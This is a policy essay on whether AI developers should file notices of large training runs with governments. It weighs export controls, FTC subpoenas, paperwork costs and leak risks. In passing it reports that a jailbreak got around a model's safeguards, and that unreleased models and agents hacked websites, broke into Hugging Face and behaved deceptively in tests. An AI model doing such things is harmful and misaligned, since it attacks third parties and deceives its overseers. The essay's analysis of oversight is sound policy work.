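Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, proposes a filing with that kind of information. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies had promised to assess the risks of their models before and during training, where appropriate, and to share with governments what they could not publish. Belfield suggests that before a large training run they should disclose:

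- when they expect it to start and finish
- how much compute they expect to use
- what is in the training data, such as the share of biological sequences
- how capable they expect the model to be, and whether it may reach a danger threshold
- how they will watch for unexpected abilities during training
- where the cluster is, who owns it, what powers it and how large it is
- how they protect the run from spies and saboteurs
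- who will test the model, with what resources and for how many weeks

Belfield wants companies to publish some of this and give the rest only to their home governments. The training dates are probably the most useful part, because officials can use them to work out how long they have to prepare. Government testers could keep staff free for the week when training ends, and a national cyber agency could help guard the cluster during training. Belfield also thinks that schools and job centres could prepare, but this is less convincing because a head teacher can do little with the date a model will finish training.

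Officials can also check Belfield's items against one another. Suppose a company declares a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP lasting 90 days on 100,000 H100s. At 30% of their 16-bit speed, those chips would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The declared run would need only about a fifth of that, so officials could ask what else the chips will be doing. Belfield suggests making the same comparison with the size of the dataset and the expected abilities.

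How much warning officials get depends on what they are preparing for. On a cluster that just meets the 2024 American threshold, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 39 days. If the company then waits two months to release the model, a notice filed on the first day of training gives the government more than three months before customers have it. But after 39 days, the company's staff can use the model and a spy can steal the finished version.

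In its 2024 proposal in the Federal Register, the US Commerce Department said the answers would help the government decide whether to stimulate the development of certain models, which models were reliable and secure enough for military products, and whether it needed to invest in defences against dangerous abilities. The last of these resembles the invented example. The other two decisions are slow enough that a quarterly report would arrive in time, and a defence ministry can make the seller prove that a model is reliable before it signs a contract.

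### The export controls of June 2026

The restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are a good real-world test because the government made a major decision about two models and the sequence of events is fairly well known. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong safeguards and released Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners.

The Commerce Department's letter barring foreigners from using Fable and Mythos arrived at 5:21 pm that Friday. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the department allowed some American organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Public access to Fable resumed the next day.

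The cause was a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards, which Amazon researchers had found in Fable. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that officials learned of it through Amazon's chief executive. Officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald.

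The Trump administration and Anthropic disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that the jailbreak unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model, Mythos. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, and said much weaker models could find the same software flaws.

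A filing that listed the training compute, the dates of the run and the company's address would probably not have changed the US government's decision to suspend access to Fable 5. The government already knew about the models involved, since Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials had helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. They changed their minds because of a jailbreak that outsiders found after release, so Anthropic could not have included it in a filing.

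The government might have carried out its decision better if officials had asked, before release, how Anthropic would keep particular groups of people off a model. They would have learned that the company couldn't identify foreigners, and that a ban on foreigners would cut off Americans too. They might still have sent the same letter. The unannounced successor to Mythos is a stronger argument for filings, because officials may not have known it existed.

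In a second case from the same month, the government knew about a model early enough to limit its release. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI initially gave its new GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers, at the government's request. Nobody had to switch off a product that people were already using. But the government did this without a compulsory register, so the case supports early notice more than a legal duty to give it.

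Information is also of little use to officials who have no suitable way to act on it. Reddie calls export controls a blunt tool because Congress designed them for goods and technical data that cross borders, whereas Anthropic's models stay on its servers and only their answers cross borders. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the directive probably rests on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence. The department had often sent such letters to chip companies, but never one this broad.

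At a hearing in July, members of Congress objected to the government governing by private letter. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, said the letter had not needed a review by other departments. When asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, he said companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. He may be right that the threat encourages companies to cooperate, but it would work least well on a developer whose model officials had never heard of.

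### Three remedies for undisclosed models

The America First Policy Institute has three proposals for models that companies use internally and haven't announced. The government could extend its voluntary testing arrangement to these models, require the top companies to hand them over for testing, or ask for periodic reports. Each proposal would apply once a model matched or beat the company's best existing model on the government's classified tests, even if the company was still developing it.

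Giving the government the model would help it prepare the most. Officials could use the model to find security flaws in their own networks before anyone else did, whereas a report would only tell them that such a model existed. The institute itself says awareness may not be enough. But its reports would include weaknesses in the company's models and infrastructure, which officials might not discover by testing a model for a few weeks.

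Extending the voluntary arrangement would be easiest, and the government may already have done so. The order, as quoted in IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, mentions models under development, which could allow it. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had finalised the details in August but not published them. They were still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said that outsiders didn't know, among other things, which models were covered.

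All three remedies would give officials less time than Belfield's notice, because a model has to exist before anyone can test it. But they would produce fewer false alarms, because officials would hear about abilities a model has rather than ones its developer expects. Companies retrain their models constantly, though, and each small improvement would set a new company record and require another disclosure, so the institute would need to define how large an improvement triggers one.

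### What a filing provides besides facts

It is a crime in the United States to knowingly make a materially false statement to a federal agency, even if the speaker is not under oath. The 2024 proposal didn't specify a penalty for false answers, but this general law would have covered them. The law also covers what companies tell the government voluntarily, but a company can avoid that liability by saying nothing unless it has a legal duty to file.

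A filing can also lead officials to ask a company for more detail. Under the 2024 proposal, most of the information would have come from companies' answers to the Bureau's follow-up questions. An official who noticed something odd could have asked about it without first showing that the company had done anything wrong.

In an emergency, a named contact would be more useful for a developer that has never sold anything, such as Safe Superintelligence, than for a famous company. Anthropic's technical staff were at the Commerce Department on the Monday after the letter, and nobody needed a register to find them.

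Officials who read such filings every quarter would plausibly learn the field and get better at spotting unusual ones, but the government has other ways to build expertise. Kessler told the hearing that assessing models was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body whose staff learn by testing them.

### Can the government simply ask?

A sceptic could say that officials don't need a standing register because they can demand any information when they want it. The Defense Production Act, on which the 2024 rule relied, lets the president subpoena information, inspect a company's premises and take sworn testimony where needed to administer the Act. A subpoena can also cover internal emails and test logs that no company would attach to a form.

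The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, is now testing this approach. On 14 October 2026 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, asking for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The subpoenas followed a series of incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and an FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

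These demands will probably produce more detail than any law that requires developers to register. But they came seven weeks after OpenAI published its own report on its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the investigation itself began in the summer. A delay of months is acceptable for an agency considering a court case, but too long for one that needs to protect a network from a new model.

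The FTC is also limited to investigating practices that may be unfair to consumers or deceive them. It evidently thinks these include safety incidents with unreleased models, perhaps because companies had made promises to customers about safety. Questions about a training run that had harmed nobody and had no customers would be harder to justify.

The main problem with relying on subpoenas is that officials need a reason to send one. In the invented example, the press reveals 15 dangerous models in every 100 cases and misses 5. A subpoena prompted by a newspaper story could add detail about the 15, but it would not help officials find the other 5. The government could instead send every large developer the same questions about its plans each quarter, but that would amount to a reporting rule.

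Subpoenas have an advantage over a general rule because they spare companies that officials have no reason to question, but they are hard on the companies that receive them. Anthropic told investors that the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change its models, and that it expected to remain a target of disproportionate scrutiny. Under a rule with a fixed threshold, its competitors would at least have to answer the same questions.

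### What the paperwork would cost

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that its 2024 rule would take 5,000 hours a year across all the new respondents. Three business associations divided this by 15, the largest number of companies the Bureau expected to report, and got about 333 hours for each. That is a little over 80 hours per quarterly report, or about a week's work for two people.

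All three thought this estimate too low. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* says that it "vastly underestimates" the work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) says it is too low because a company would have to consult the teams that run its computers, build its models, test them and forecast customer demand, as well as each team's lawyers. The 333 hours that the Chamber describes as the Bureau's highest estimate per company is actually the lowest, because the same total divided among five companies would be 1,000 hours each.

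Belfield replies that companies already hold all the information he wants, because nobody starts such an expensive project without planning it. That is a fair point, but a company still has to collect the facts, agree on them internally and have lawyers check every sentence, particularly if a false statement is a crime.

Even so, the cost of filing looks small next to that of training. None of the three associations gives its own figure. If the Bureau's estimate was ten times too low and staff time costs $200 an hour, the whole industry would spend $10 million a year on filing, compared with roughly $250 million for a single training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The proposal also required only notice, not permission, so a company could start training before its staff finished writing their answers.

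The burden on small companies is a more serious concern in principle. The SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, warned that frequent reports could burden start-ups. The 2024 thresholds would have excluded nearly all of them, and a company that can pay for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP can pay someone to report it. The objection would become stronger if the threshold stayed fixed while computing became cheaper.

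### More often or less often?

All three associations wanted fewer reports. CCIA and the SIIA asked for one or two a year, and the Chamber asked for one. CCIA also wanted 60 days to answer the Bureau's questions instead of 30.

Two reports a year would still have told officials about every run a company had planned by the filing date, because each notice had to cover the following six months. An annual notice would need to cover a full year to do the same, and few AI companies can plan that far ahead with any confidence. Neither schedule would handle changes of plan well. At the pace of early 2026, a leading laboratory could release three or four major models between half-yearly reports.

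Other respondents thought that even quarterly reports were too slow. The think tank IAPS warned in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* that they might miss sudden breakthroughs, and wanted the Bureau to be able to request extra reports at any time. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, written for the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, Chaudhry (2024) wanted companies to report unforeseen dangerous abilities within a week of discovery. Both also wanted a way for employees to contact the Bureau directly, which would help when a company's report was misleading or its own experts disagreed.

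The two sides are mostly talking about different information. The companies complained about compiling long answers every three months, and much of that information, such as who owns a cluster, changes slowly. Chaudhry and IAPS worried about sudden events, which a company can report in a paragraph. A long report once a year, with short notices within days of a new plan or an unexpected ability, would meet most of both sides' demands.

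### Secrets in one place

A register of training runs would be worth stealing because a single breach might reveal every company's plans. SIIA pointed to recent breaches of government-held data, and both SIIA and CCIA objected to the Bureau's plan to receive notices by email. SIIA suggested a secure portal and an isolated system with strict limits on who could copy anything. All three associations also wanted a clear exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government documents. The Bureau had already promised to keep the answers confidential under the Defense Production Act.

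In the invented example, filings provide 3 units of value beyond press reports. If storing them added three percentage points to the chance of a theft that does 100 units of harm, the expected harm would cancel that benefit.

The danger from a stolen filing depends on what it contains. Satellite pictures already show where the large clusters are, so a thief would gain little from their addresses. A description of a company's defences or an unrepaired weakness in its model would be far more useful to an attacker. Belfield would therefore have companies tell the public only that their security was good enough, and give the details to the government. But the government would still have to keep those details safe, and the periodic reports proposed by the America First Policy Institute would send lists of weaknesses to several agencies.

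Officials can reduce the risk of a leak by collecting less, as CCIA and the SIIA recommended. They could also inspect the most sensitive documents at the company without taking copies. IAPS, however, wants the Bureau to pass important safety information to other bodies that could use it. Each extra reader makes a leak more likely, but an agency can't act on a warning that the Bureau doesn't share. IAPS proposes clear criteria for who should receive which reports.

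Government secrecy also puts some developers at a disadvantage. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely left out when the White House previewed its unpublished testing framework. The large companies that had seen the framework could prepare their next models for the review, while other developers had to guess what was in it.

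### Models that anyone can download

Early notice is more useful when a developer plans to publish a model's weights. In June, Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 three days after release because the model ran on its own servers. Nobody can switch off a model that thousands of people have copied, and Reddie notes that open-weight models have so far escaped export restrictions for this reason. Officials who want to prepare for such a model, or persuade its developer to wait, have to do so before release.

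Filing could also be harder for open projects than for companies. Volunteers spread over several countries may have no manager who knows the project's plans and no lawyer who can sign a form, and it may be unclear which of them is legally responsible. Few such groups can afford a run of 10²⁶ FLOP today, but these difficulties would become common if the threshold were much lower.

A registry's effects depend on its penalties as well as on what developers must report. The 2023 proposal by Hadfield and colleagues would make it unlawful to use an unregistered model above the threshold. If a foreign developer published a large model without registering it, every American who downloaded it would be breaking the law, including researchers testing it for dangers. A rule that put the duty only on developers would avoid this, but would do nothing about foreign developers outside U.S. jurisdiction.

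### False reassurance

A register can make a government less safe if officials trust it too much. In the invented example, suppose that the press reveals nothing and that only a quarter of the dangerous models appear in filings. When there is no filing, the probability of a dangerous model is still about 16% (0.15 ÷ 0.95), which is above one in seven. A careful government would keep preparing every time, so its expected loss would remain 16 and the register would be worth nothing. If officials took an empty register to mean that nothing was coming, the expected loss would be:

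0.05 × (10 + 30) + 0.15 × 100 = 17

They would have done better without the register.

Chaudhry warned that test results could also give a false sense of security if the testers weren't experts in, say, biological weapons. He wanted companies to describe their testers' experience and financial interests without naming the testers, and to send the raw data, including odd results that testers often leave out as unrepresentative. Raw data is useful because an average can hide the one attempt in a thousand in which a model produced something dangerous.

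By contrast, the SIIA feared that the Bureau would receive so much material that the reports became less useful. Fifteen companies reporting four times a year would send 60 reports a year. A small team could read those closely if they were short, but not if each included the raw data from every test. The Bureau could have asked for summaries that included the worst results, then used its follow-up questions to get the raw data behind the few that worried it.
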